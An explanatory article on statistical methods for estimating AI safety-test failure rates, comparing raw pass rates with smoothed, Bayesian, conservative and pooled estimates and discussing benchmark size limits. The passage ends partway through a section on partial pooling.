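# Fitted and smoothed estimates of AI failure rates compared with raw pass rates

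## What a pass rate estimates, and what a fitted model adds

In a safety test, an AI system answers a set of prompts, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, labels each answer a pass or a failure. If k of n answers are failures, the raw failure rate is k/n and the raw pass rate is 1 − k/n.

Beyond the count, testers usually want to know the failure rate, which is the probability that the judge labels an answer a failure when the prompt comes from a stated distribution. A tester can use k/n as the estimate, or fit a statistical model to the results and calculate the rate from the model. The simplest fitted estimate is a smoothed one, which pulls the raw rate toward a value that seemed plausible before the test. More complex statistical models also estimate how difficult each prompt is, or extend a curve beyond the range of the test data. Every fitted estimate adds assumptions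 to the data, and whether it is more accurate than the raw rate depends on those assumptions and on which rate the tester wants to know.

### Four rates a tester may want

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 300 requests for dangerous information, once each, and the chatbot complies with 3 of them. The raw failure rate is 1%, but what that figure estimates depends on which wider set of requests and responses it is meant to represent.

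One reading concerns only those 300 prompts. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, and the failure rate on these prompts is the average of the 300 probabilities. Running each prompt once gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

A pass rate can also be read more broadly as an estimate of performance on the test distribution, the source of the prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and takes the average over that population as the quantity to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance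 on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy".

The two targets need different error bars. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

If only the fixed prompts matter, the first part drops out. The usual standard error includes it, so the usual interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of that publication. For the broader target, both parts count, and asking each question K times shrinks only the second. How much that helps depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If the model fails each prompt 1% of the time, ten answers to one prompt are as informative as single answers to ten prompts.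 If it always fails 1% of prompts and never fails the rest, the nine extra answers add no information.

Another target is the deployment distribution, meaning the prompts the system receives in use. It may differ greatly from the test distribution, because testers often write prompts to provoke a failure and users write most of theirs for ordinary purposes.

Finally, a tester may care about the worst case, which a good average can hide. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated both the average refusal rate and the lowest rate on any prompt for GPT-4o mini, using 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of refusals. The model nearly always refused most of the prompts, but the estimated probability that at least one prompt had a refusal rate under 2% was 0.9. Anyone who sent such a prompt repeatedly would get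 a harmful answer almost every time.

The worst-case estimate also depends most on modelling assumptions. For example, a tester might collect 15 answers to each of 100 prompts and see no failures. If the tester starts by assuming that every refusal rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, independently for each prompt, the fitted estimate of the lowest refusal rate among the 100 is about 73%. Because the data contain no failures, that low figure comes from the starting assumption, applied 100 times. An attacker could also write a prompt with a lower refusal rate than any of the 100.

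### The binomial standard error and its failures

If the n prompts are independent draws from the test distribution and each gets one answer, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs heads in n tosses of a biased coin. With p for the true failure rate, the raw rate has standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The tester does not know p, so they estimate the standard error using k/n instead. For 3 failures in 300, the estimate is 0.57 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval, often called the Wald interval, is the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

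*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. This omission matters for rankings. The paper *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

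Independence is the assumption that most often fails. Test writers produce prompts in families, and ten rewordings of one request carry less information than ten separate requests. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error that allowed for grouping by passage was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carried as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models in strategic games, intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times as wide as intervals that did not.

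Even with independent prompts, the ±1.96 rule rests on the central limit theorem, which guarantees only that the average of many draws is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that this takes more draws than evaluators suppose, and that the theorem shouldn't be used on tests of fewer than a few hundred items. To measure the problem, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% interval from the ±1.96 rule contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often at smaller sizes. When a model passes or fails every item, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

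The drop from 95% to 92.5% comes from simulations in which most success rates were well away from 0 and 1. Safety tests usually have rates near 0 or 1, where coverage falls further and the problem persists at larger sample sizes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the nominal 95% Wald interval for a true rate of 0.5%, and found that it falls from 94.5% at 591 trials to 79.2% at 592. With one failure in 591 trials, the top of the interval is just above 0.5%, but with one failure in 592 it is just below, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. Coverage drops sharply because one failure is a common result at that sample size. The interval's reliability depends on the expected number of failures, and a few hundred prompts are too few when the model fails on one in 200. With 300 prompts and a true rate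 of 0.5%, 22% of tests have no failures, and in each of these the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0.

Better intervals are available and take no extra computation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval. Both came close to their nominal coverage in the simulation. The Bayesian interval had an advantage because its starting assumption matched the way the simulation drew its true rates, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they removed that match by simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the Wald interval.

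For 3 failures in 300 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 2.9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example near the other end of the scale. For a success rate of 0.88 on 30 items, the Wald interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955. In both cases the Wilson interval is centred closer to one half than the Wald interval. Its centre is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), with z = 1.96, so the formula is already a form of smoothing that in effect adds about two failures and two passes to the data.

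### Smoothing and the Beta prior

The general smoothed estimate is

(k + sm)/(n + s)

where m is the prior mean, the failure rate the tester expected before the test, and s is the prior strength. The effect is the same as adding s imaginary trials, of which a share m failed. The raw rate gets weight n/(n + s) and the prior mean gets the rest, so with n = 100 and s = 20 the data count for five sixths of the answer.

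The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The tester starts by describing the plausible failure rates with a Beta distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, sm and s(1 − m). After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is also a Beta, with parameters sm + k and s(1 − m) + n − k. Its mean is the smoothed estimate, and its percentiles give an interval for the failure rate. Kher and colleagues apply this update to each prompt separately.

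Two standard choices set m to one half. Laplace smoothing uses s = 2, which corresponds to a uniform prior, where every rate is equally likely. Jeffreys smoothing uses s = 1, which puts more of the prior near 0 and 1. For a test with 0 failures in 300, they give the following results.

| Method | Result for 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/301, or 0.17% |
| Laplace | 1/302, or 0.33% |
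| One-sided 95% upper bound | 0.99% |

The last row is an upper bound and needs no prior. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, about three times the Laplace estimate and six times the Jeffreys estimate.

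A prior can also include real data. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests basing it on results from a related model, such as the previous version of the one under test. Each earlier result counts as one trial, so 200 old results have as much weight as 200 new ones. This is efficient if the new version behaves like the old one, but if a change in training has made it less safe, the old results make its estimated failure rate too low.

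Smoothing with a uniform prior doesn't change rankings when every model gets the same number of trials, because it then applies the same increasing function to every raw rate. With unequal numbers of trials, the order can reverse. A model with 0 failures in 10 trials has a lower raw failure rate than a model with 1 in 300, but Laplace smoothing estimates their failure rates at 8.3% and 0.7%.

### When smoothing lowers the error

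The standard yardstick is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions of the test. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The raw rate has no bias, so its mean squared error is p(1 − p)/n. The smoothed estimate has a smaller variance, np(1 − p)/(n + s)², but a bias of s(m − p)/(n + s). Smoothing wins when

[np(1 − p) + s²(m − p)²]/(n + s)² < p(1 − p)/n

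Multiplying through by (n + s)² and moving the first term across leaves s²(m − p)² < p(1 − p)(2s + s²/n). Dividing by s² gives the condition

(m − p)² < p(1 − p)(2/s + 1/n)

Smoothing improves on the raw rate only if the prior mean is close enough to the true rate, and a stronger prior has to be closer. With a true rate of 1%, 100 trials and a prior strength of 20, the right-hand side is 0.0099 × 0.11. Its square root is 0.033, so smoothing has a lower typical error (root mean squared error) than the raw rate for any prior mean below about 4.3%. The next table gives typical errors in percentage points.

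| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.99 |
| Smoothed, prior mean 1% | 0.83 |
| Smoothed, prior mean 2% | 0.85 |
| Smoothed, prior mean 10% | 1.71 |
| Smoothed, prior mean 50% | 8.21 |

A prior mean that is four times too high does not make the estimate worse, but even an exactly correct prior mean improves it only modestly.

Under this condition, with 300 trials, Laplace smoothing beats the raw rate only if the true failure rate is between about 15% and 85%, and Jeffreys smoothing only if it is between about 9% and 91%. In most safety tests of current models, the failure rate falls outside both ranges. At a true rate of 0.1%, the typical error of the Laplace estimate is about twice that of the raw rate. Hariri and colleagues rightly describe the Bayesian estimate as the one with the smallest squared error, but that holds on average over true rates drawn from the prior, and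 a uniform prior puts 99% of its weight on failure rates above 1%.

Mean squared error is an odd measure for safety because it penalises an underestimate no more than an overestimate of the same size. In the example with a true rate of 1% and 100 trials, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a typical error of 1.00 points, against 0.99 for the raw rate. A prior with a mean of zero and a strength of 20 would give a smaller error than the raw rate, even though it lowers every estimated failure rate by a sixth. Anyone who regards a missed danger as worse than a false alarm needs either an upper bound alongside the estimate or a measure that penalises underestimates more.

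### The parts of the error that smoothing leaves alone

Sampling noise is only one reason why an estimate may miss the deployment rate. The whole error is a sum of four gaps:

- sampling noise, the gap between this estimate and the average estimate over repeated tests;
- model misfit, the gap between that average and the failure rate on the test distribution as the judge labels it;
- judge error, the gap between that rate and the one an accurate judge would find;
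- distribution shift, the gap between the accurately judged rates on the test distribution and in deployment.

The raw rate has zero misfit. Smoothing reduces the sampling noise but introduces misfit, in the form of the bias s(m − p)/(n + s). It doesn't correct either of the other two sources of error.

Those two can easily be the largest. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, the true failure rate on the test distribution is 0.5%, and the rate in deployment is 2%. The standard error is 0.22 percentage points and the gap between the two rates is 1.5 points, which together give a typical error of 1.52 points. A smoother that removed all the sampling noise would reduce this only to 1.50. Running 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would do no better, and would put a very narrow interval around the wrong rate. A prior mean taken from deployment records could move the estimate toward the deployment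 rate, but the improvement would come from the records. Even with a prior mean of 2% and a strength of 100, the estimate would average only 0.64%.

The failure rate in testing may also be far higher than the rate among ordinary users if testers or attackers pick prompts because they are likely to cause failure.

Judge error is similar, because scoring more prompts with the same faulty judge only repeats the fault. Kher and colleagues point out that if the judge is a model that can label the same answer differently on different occasions, the estimated probability describes the system and the judge together. Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected scores from model judges produce too many false findings, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters.

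Larger fitted models can remove more noise, but they can also add more error when they fit the data poorly. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that gives each question its own difficulty. The fitted estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. Those intervals are reliable only if the regression describes the data well. NIST notes that the method needs more assumptions than averaging does, though it also offers some ways to check them. Partial pooling, which uses data from many small groups of prompts to help estimate each group's rate, involves a similar tradeoff.

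### The case for the raw rate

Critics of normal-approximation error bars accept the raw rate k/n and object only to the interval around it. A tester can fully answer their objection by reporting the raw rate with a Wilson interval.

If the prompts are random draws from the test distribution, the raw rate's average over repeated tests equals the failure rate on that distribution as the judge labels it, whatever that rate is. No smoothed estimate with a fixed prior has this property, which matters when someone combines many tests. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average of many raw rates from 300-prompt tests approaches 0.1%. The average of the Laplace estimates from the same tests approaches 0.43%, because each estimate adds one imaginary failure to the count.

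The raw pass rate is also easy to audit. An outsider with the test log can recount the failures, while checking a fitted estimate also requires checking the model and the prior. The raw rate leaves a developer less room to choose a flattering answer. With 3 failures in 300, a developer who adopts a prior mean of 0.1% and a strength of 1,000, perhaps citing an earlier model, can report a failure rate of 0.31% instead of 1%. Bowyer and colleagues warn that informative priors can tighten the error bars, but that the knowledge needed to set them well is usually missing or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias.

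A developer can still distort the raw rate by picking easy prompts or a lenient judge, although that would distort a fitted estimate as well. A more serious weakness is that a raw rate of 0 in 300 gives a forecast of no failures in ten million uses, while the upper bound from the same data is almost 100,000. If developers publish k and n beside any fitted figure, along with where the prompts came from, readers can compute that bound themselves and replace the developer's prior with their own.

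## A benchmark on which the model never fails

AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests that testers use to check whether a chatbot refuses. If a chatbot refuses all 520, its raw failure rate is zero, but its failure rate in deployment is almost certainly higher. A model that picks its words partly at random gives some small probability to a very wide range of answers, and users will phrase requests in ways that aren't on the list.

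Many chatbots that sometimes fail would also pass this test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 520 independent prompts is (1 − p)⁵²⁰, which is 59% when p is 0.1% and 95% when p is 0.01%. The result therefore can't distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts from one that fails once in a million.

The tester can calculate the 95% upper bound from the previous section, about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. For 520 prompts, the exact 95% bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts, and the true rate could be anywhere below it.

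### How the prior determines the smoothed estimate

When there are no failures, the smoothed estimate from the previous section simplifies to

m × s/(n + s)

where m is the prior mean and s the prior strength. The test only scales down the prior mean, by a fraction that depends on the number of prompts and the strength of the prior. The table gives the results of four priors for the same 520 refusals.

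| Prior | Estimated failure rate | Expected failures in 10 million similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 0.19% | 19,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.096% | 9,600 |
| Mean 0.1%, strength 1,000 | 0.066% | 6,600 |
| Mean 0.001%, strength 1,000 | 0.00066% | 66 |

The highest estimate is about 290 times the lowest. The last two rows could come from two testers who disagree about how safe the previous version of the chatbot was. The new test does little to settle their disagreement because the first tester's prior implied a 66% chance of no failures and the second's implied nearly 100%, so neither has much reason to be surprised. The uniform prior implied a chance of only 0.2%, which is a good reason to reject it, but the data are consistent with a wide range of more optimistic priors.

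### Kaur's likelihood ratio

Instead of estimating the rate, a tester can ask how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an elevated failure rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

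Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

The tester multiplies the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so a tester who gave the elevated rate a 50% chance would lower that to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.07, and the same tester would lower it to 7%.

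If the tester wants the ratio to be no larger than some threshold τ, the number of prompts must satisfy

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

A run of 138 prompts without a failure halves the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and a run of 458 cuts them tenfold. If both rates are ten times lower, the test has to be about ten times larger.

Kaur also uses a simpler standard, the false-certification probability, which is the chance that a model with failure rate p completes the test without failing. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 prompts when p is 1% and about 3,000 when p is 0.1%. This is the rule of three solved for the number of prompts. AdvBench is large enough for the first case but not the second.

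The threshold τ depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is and on the prior odds. A regulator who thinks that deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds, needs τ = 0.01. This takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% rate and about 92,000 at 0.01%. If the regulator instead starts at ten to one in the model's favour, τ rises to 0.1 and 458 prompts are enough at 1%. Comparing two rates therefore still depends on the prior, and a favourable one here halves the number of prompts needed.

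Kaur's two theorems come from fixing N, the largest number of independent trials that a tester can afford. The boundary between them is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

A clean result on a feasible test can meet the threshold if the elevated rate is above p_min, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials, a comparison rate half the elevated one, and the modest aim of halving the odds, p_min is about 1.4 failures in 100,000 prompts. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below p_min, because the underlying rates are mostly unmeasured. For any category that does, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

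The theorems restate the sample-size formula, and Kaur does not claim they are mathematically new. The boundary depends on r. If the alternative is a model that never fails, r is 0 and the boundary drops to 0.7 in 100,000. If the acceptable rate is 90% of the elevated one, the boundary rises to about 7 in 100,000. The theorems also assume a fixed judging standard. A stricter judge who counts borderline answers as failures raises p, which may move a category above the boundary. Testers can also make failures more common during the test with methods such as active red teaming, to which Kaur extends the formula, or sampling methods for rare failures.

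### One failure compared with none

If exactly one of the n prompts produces a failure, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

One failure in 520 prompts is 1.54 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it raises a 50% belief in the higher rate to 61%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The single failure provides 0.63 bits of evidence and a clean result provides 0.38, so the failure is the stronger evidence.

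The two are equally strong at what Kaur calls the crossing rate,

p× ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and a halved rate. Below it one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the order reverses. The reason is that a failure is twice as likely at the elevated rate as at half that rate, and this factor of two is the same for common and rare failures. The 519 passes pull in the other direction by an amount that does vary. When failures are very rare, passes are almost certain under both hypotheses and carry almost no information, so the factor of two is nearly all the evidence there is. When failures are common, a long run of passes would be surprising at the elevated rate, and the passes outweigh the failure.

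According to Kaur, a clean result at a 1% rate provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% failure rate averages 5.2 failures in 520 prompts and a model with a 0.5% rate averages 2.6, so a tester who sees only one should lean toward the lower rate. A single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result favours it more strongly.

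A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful answer, a possibility that no number of passes can rule out.

### The audit of eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used evaluation suites, five of which the paper names. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit measures the suites' size, not their quality. The table gives the chance that a model with a 1% or 0.1% failure rate would pass each named suite without a failure.

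| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at 1% | Chance of a clean result at 0.1% | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% failure rate, but none has the 3,000 needed for 0.1%. For a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts, roughly 140 times the number in the largest suite.

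Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur simulated tests of a model with a 1% failure rate and another with 0.5%, and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference. The significance test detected it 23% of the time on AdvBench and 59% on SafetyBench, the best of the eight benchmarks. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

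Kaur acknowledges that the suites don't all measure the same thing. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. A perfect score on either is weak evidence about whether a model gives harmful answers, however many questions the suite contains.

The figures also treat prompts as independent. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench would count as about 274 independent prompts, which is too few even for the 1% standard. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation always makes a result with no failures weaker evidence.

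Published results often leave out what a reader needs to do these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one measure reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader can't use those numbers to calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

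Distribution shift is a larger problem. A model could pass any number of benchmark prompts and still fail often in deployment, if it fails on a kind of request that users often send but the benchmark leaves out. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and under 0.06 to the real queries. However, the real queries came mostly from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

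### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and sees no failures in t hours, there is an even chance that the next t hours will also be failure-free. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, with a uniform prior, a chatbot that has passed 520 prompts has an even chance of passing the next 521.

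A more confident prior can shorten the test, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior. In one example, Littlewood and Strigini require an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts only a thousand. They looked for priors that would satisfy the requirement after such a test. One such prior already gave a 46% chance before the test began, and the test raised this to 50%.

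In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also checked whether a fitted model could avoid the wait. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs, then extend it to predict the rate after further repairs. For one program, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the rates recorded as programmers removed the first six bugs. If extended, the line would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The model would not make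 the testing practical even if the line held that far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

Chatbot tests rarely aim for one failure in a billion, so these figures don't transfer directly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit. What a developer can show depends on how much testing is practical, and faster computers had made far more of it possible. But once extensive testing is easy, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment works and failures are recognised accurately. In a chatbot test, the judge is responsible for recognising failures.

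### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone is not enough, the assessor has to use other evidence, most naturally through the prior. A Bayesian calculation requires a complete distribution, with a probability for every range of failure rates, but an assessor can usually defend only one or two statements about them. Assessors therefore usually assume a convenient distribution such as a Beta. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to them when there are few or no failures.

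In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with only the statements they can defend. They then use the test results to update every prior consistent with those statements, and report the least favourable answer.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g, and wants to claim after a clean test that it is no higher than a looser bound b. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at g, because lower rates would explain the clean result better. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because higher rates would make the clean result less likely and the doubt easier to dismiss. The confidence in the claim after the test is then

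θ / [θ + (1 − θ)Λ], with Λ = [(1 − b)/(1 − g)]ⁿ

This Λ is Kaur's likelihood ratio, with b as the elevated rate and g as the acceptable one.

For the chatbot that refused all 520 requests, a goal of 0.01% and a bound of 0.1% give a Λ of 0.63. An assessor who was 90% confident in the goal before the test can be at least 93% confident in the bound afterward, and one who was 50% confident can be at least 61% confident. A uniform prior gives 41% confidence in the bound, and the Jeffreys prior gives 69%. Few testers could justify choosing one of those priors over the other, but a reader can ask for the evidence behind a stated 90% or 50%. To reach 95% confidence in the bound, the first assessor needs 830 prompts without a failure and the second needs 3,270.

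The method can therefore require less testing than the classical approach. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. A RAND Corporation study had used classical statistics to show that 275 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers. With the new method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Because this initial confidence can greatly reduce the driving required, it needs strong evidence.

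The conservative method becomes much stricter when failures occur. After one death, claiming a death rate of no more than 4.12 per billion miles requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence that the goal is met.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) applies the idea to the expected failure rate, the quantity that smoothing estimates. An expert who is 99% confident that the rate is below 0.05% must start with an estimate of 1.05%, because in the worst case the remaining 1% of belief is on a system that always fails. After 500 clean trials the estimate is 0.051%, far below the 0.2% from Laplace smoothing. It never falls below 0.05%, however many clean trials follow, because the expert has not specified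 how belief is spread below that point. An expert who also gives some probability to the system having no faults can reach a lower estimate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a very simple design and formal proofs could support such a belief, but there is no comparable evidence for a large language model.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior is not what the assessor actually believes. It also changes with the claim. In the chatbot example, it puts the doubt just above 0.1% when the claim is an upper bound of 0.1%, but would put it elsewhere if the claim concerned the average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one claim's least favourable prior for another gives results that are too optimistic.

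The method is conservative only about the prior. Its basic version still assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. The method also needs sufficiently detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026) later found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a self-driving car's log counts failures without recording their type, even cautious use of it can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

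An assessor can, however, include doubt about whether the test resembles deployment. Zhao and colleagues consider cars that have driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and are about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the cars, they need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the cars need to drive about 19 million more miles there without a death, and at 80% confidence they need about 170 million. The 170 million miles exceed what the first city required because the assessor's strong initial confidence that the cars met the safety goal applied only to the first city.

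## Benchmarks split into many small groups of prompts

Many safety benchmarks report a separate failure rate for each kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons, and some testers report one for each prompt. These groups often contain only a few attempts, so their raw rates differ by chance even when the model is equally safe in all of them. Suppose a benchmark has 50 harm categories with 10 attempts in each, and the true failure rate is 1% in every category. On average, about 45 categories will have no failures and about 5 will have a raw failure rate of at least 10%. A developer who tried to fix those five would be responding to chance, and a second run would probably produce failures in five others.

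Partial pooling reduces this noise by estimating all the rates together. Each category's estimate moves toward the benchmark average, and it moves further when the category has little data.

### How partial pooling works

The tester treats the true failure rates of the categories as draws from one distribution, learns that distribution from all the results, and uses it as the prior for each category. With a Beta distribution and n attempts in every category, the steps are:

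1. Estimate the prior mean m, which is close to the failure rate over the whole benchmark.
2. Estimate the prior strength s from the spread of the raw rates. Their expected variance is m(1 − m)/n × [1 + (n − 1)/(s + 1)]. If all the true rates are equal, the bracket is 1 and only sampling noise remains. The more the true rates differ, the larger the bracket and the smaller s.
3. Apply the smoothing formula (k + sm)/(n + s) to the k failures in each category.

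If the raw rates vary no more than expected by chance, s is very large and every category's estimate is close to the overall rate. When they vary much more than that, s is small, so the estimates stay close to the raw rates.

Some testers use the single best-fitting values of m and s, which is called empirical Bayes. Others also put priors on m and s and average over the plausible values, which makes the model hierarchical. The choice matters most when failures are rare, because the data then contain little information about s. In the example with 50 categories, if every true rate is 1%, the expected number of categories with two or more failures is 0.2. If the true rates instead follow a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution, which has the same mean and a strength of 50, the expected number is 0.5. These numbers are too close for one run of the benchmark to distinguish the two cases.

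When the true rates follow that distribution, pooling cuts the typical error for a category from 3.1 percentage points to 1.3. Reporting 1% for every category would give a typical error of 1.4 points, so with 10 attempts per category, nearly all the improvement comes from ignoring the category's own results.

### The Stein result

Pooling can reduce error even when the quantities have nothing to do with one another. Charles Stein discovered in 1955 that when someone estimates three or more averages from normally distributed data, a combined method can have a lower expected total squared error than the separate sample averages. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, reviewed an estimator that James and Stein published in 1961, which has a lower error than the sample averages whatever the true values are. A common version needs at least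 four averages. It pulls each average y toward ȳ, the mean of all J of them:

estimate = ȳ + c(y − ȳ), with c = 1 − (J − 3)σ²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here σ² is the sampling variance of one average. If noise alone could explain the spread of the averages, c is near 0 and the estimates all move close to ȳ. If the spread is much larger than noise would produce, c is near 1 and the estimates barely move. Efron and Morris applied the method to baseball, using the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in 1970 to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season. As a group, the pooled predictions were more accurate than the players' early averages.

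The guarantee covers total error, so the estimate for any one player can get worse. It also doesn't fully carry over to pass-or-fail data, where pooling lowers the error on average over categories that resemble the fitted prior, but not for every possible set of categories. For example, if a model always fails in half the categories and never fails in the other half, every raw rate is exactly right, and pulling the rates toward the average makes them wrong.

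### A category that doesn't fit

Suppose a tester has learned the Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior from the other categories. A category with 0 failures in 10 attempts gets an estimate of 0.5/60, or 0.8%, which is more believable than zero. A category with 3 failures in 10 gets 3.5/60, or 5.8%.

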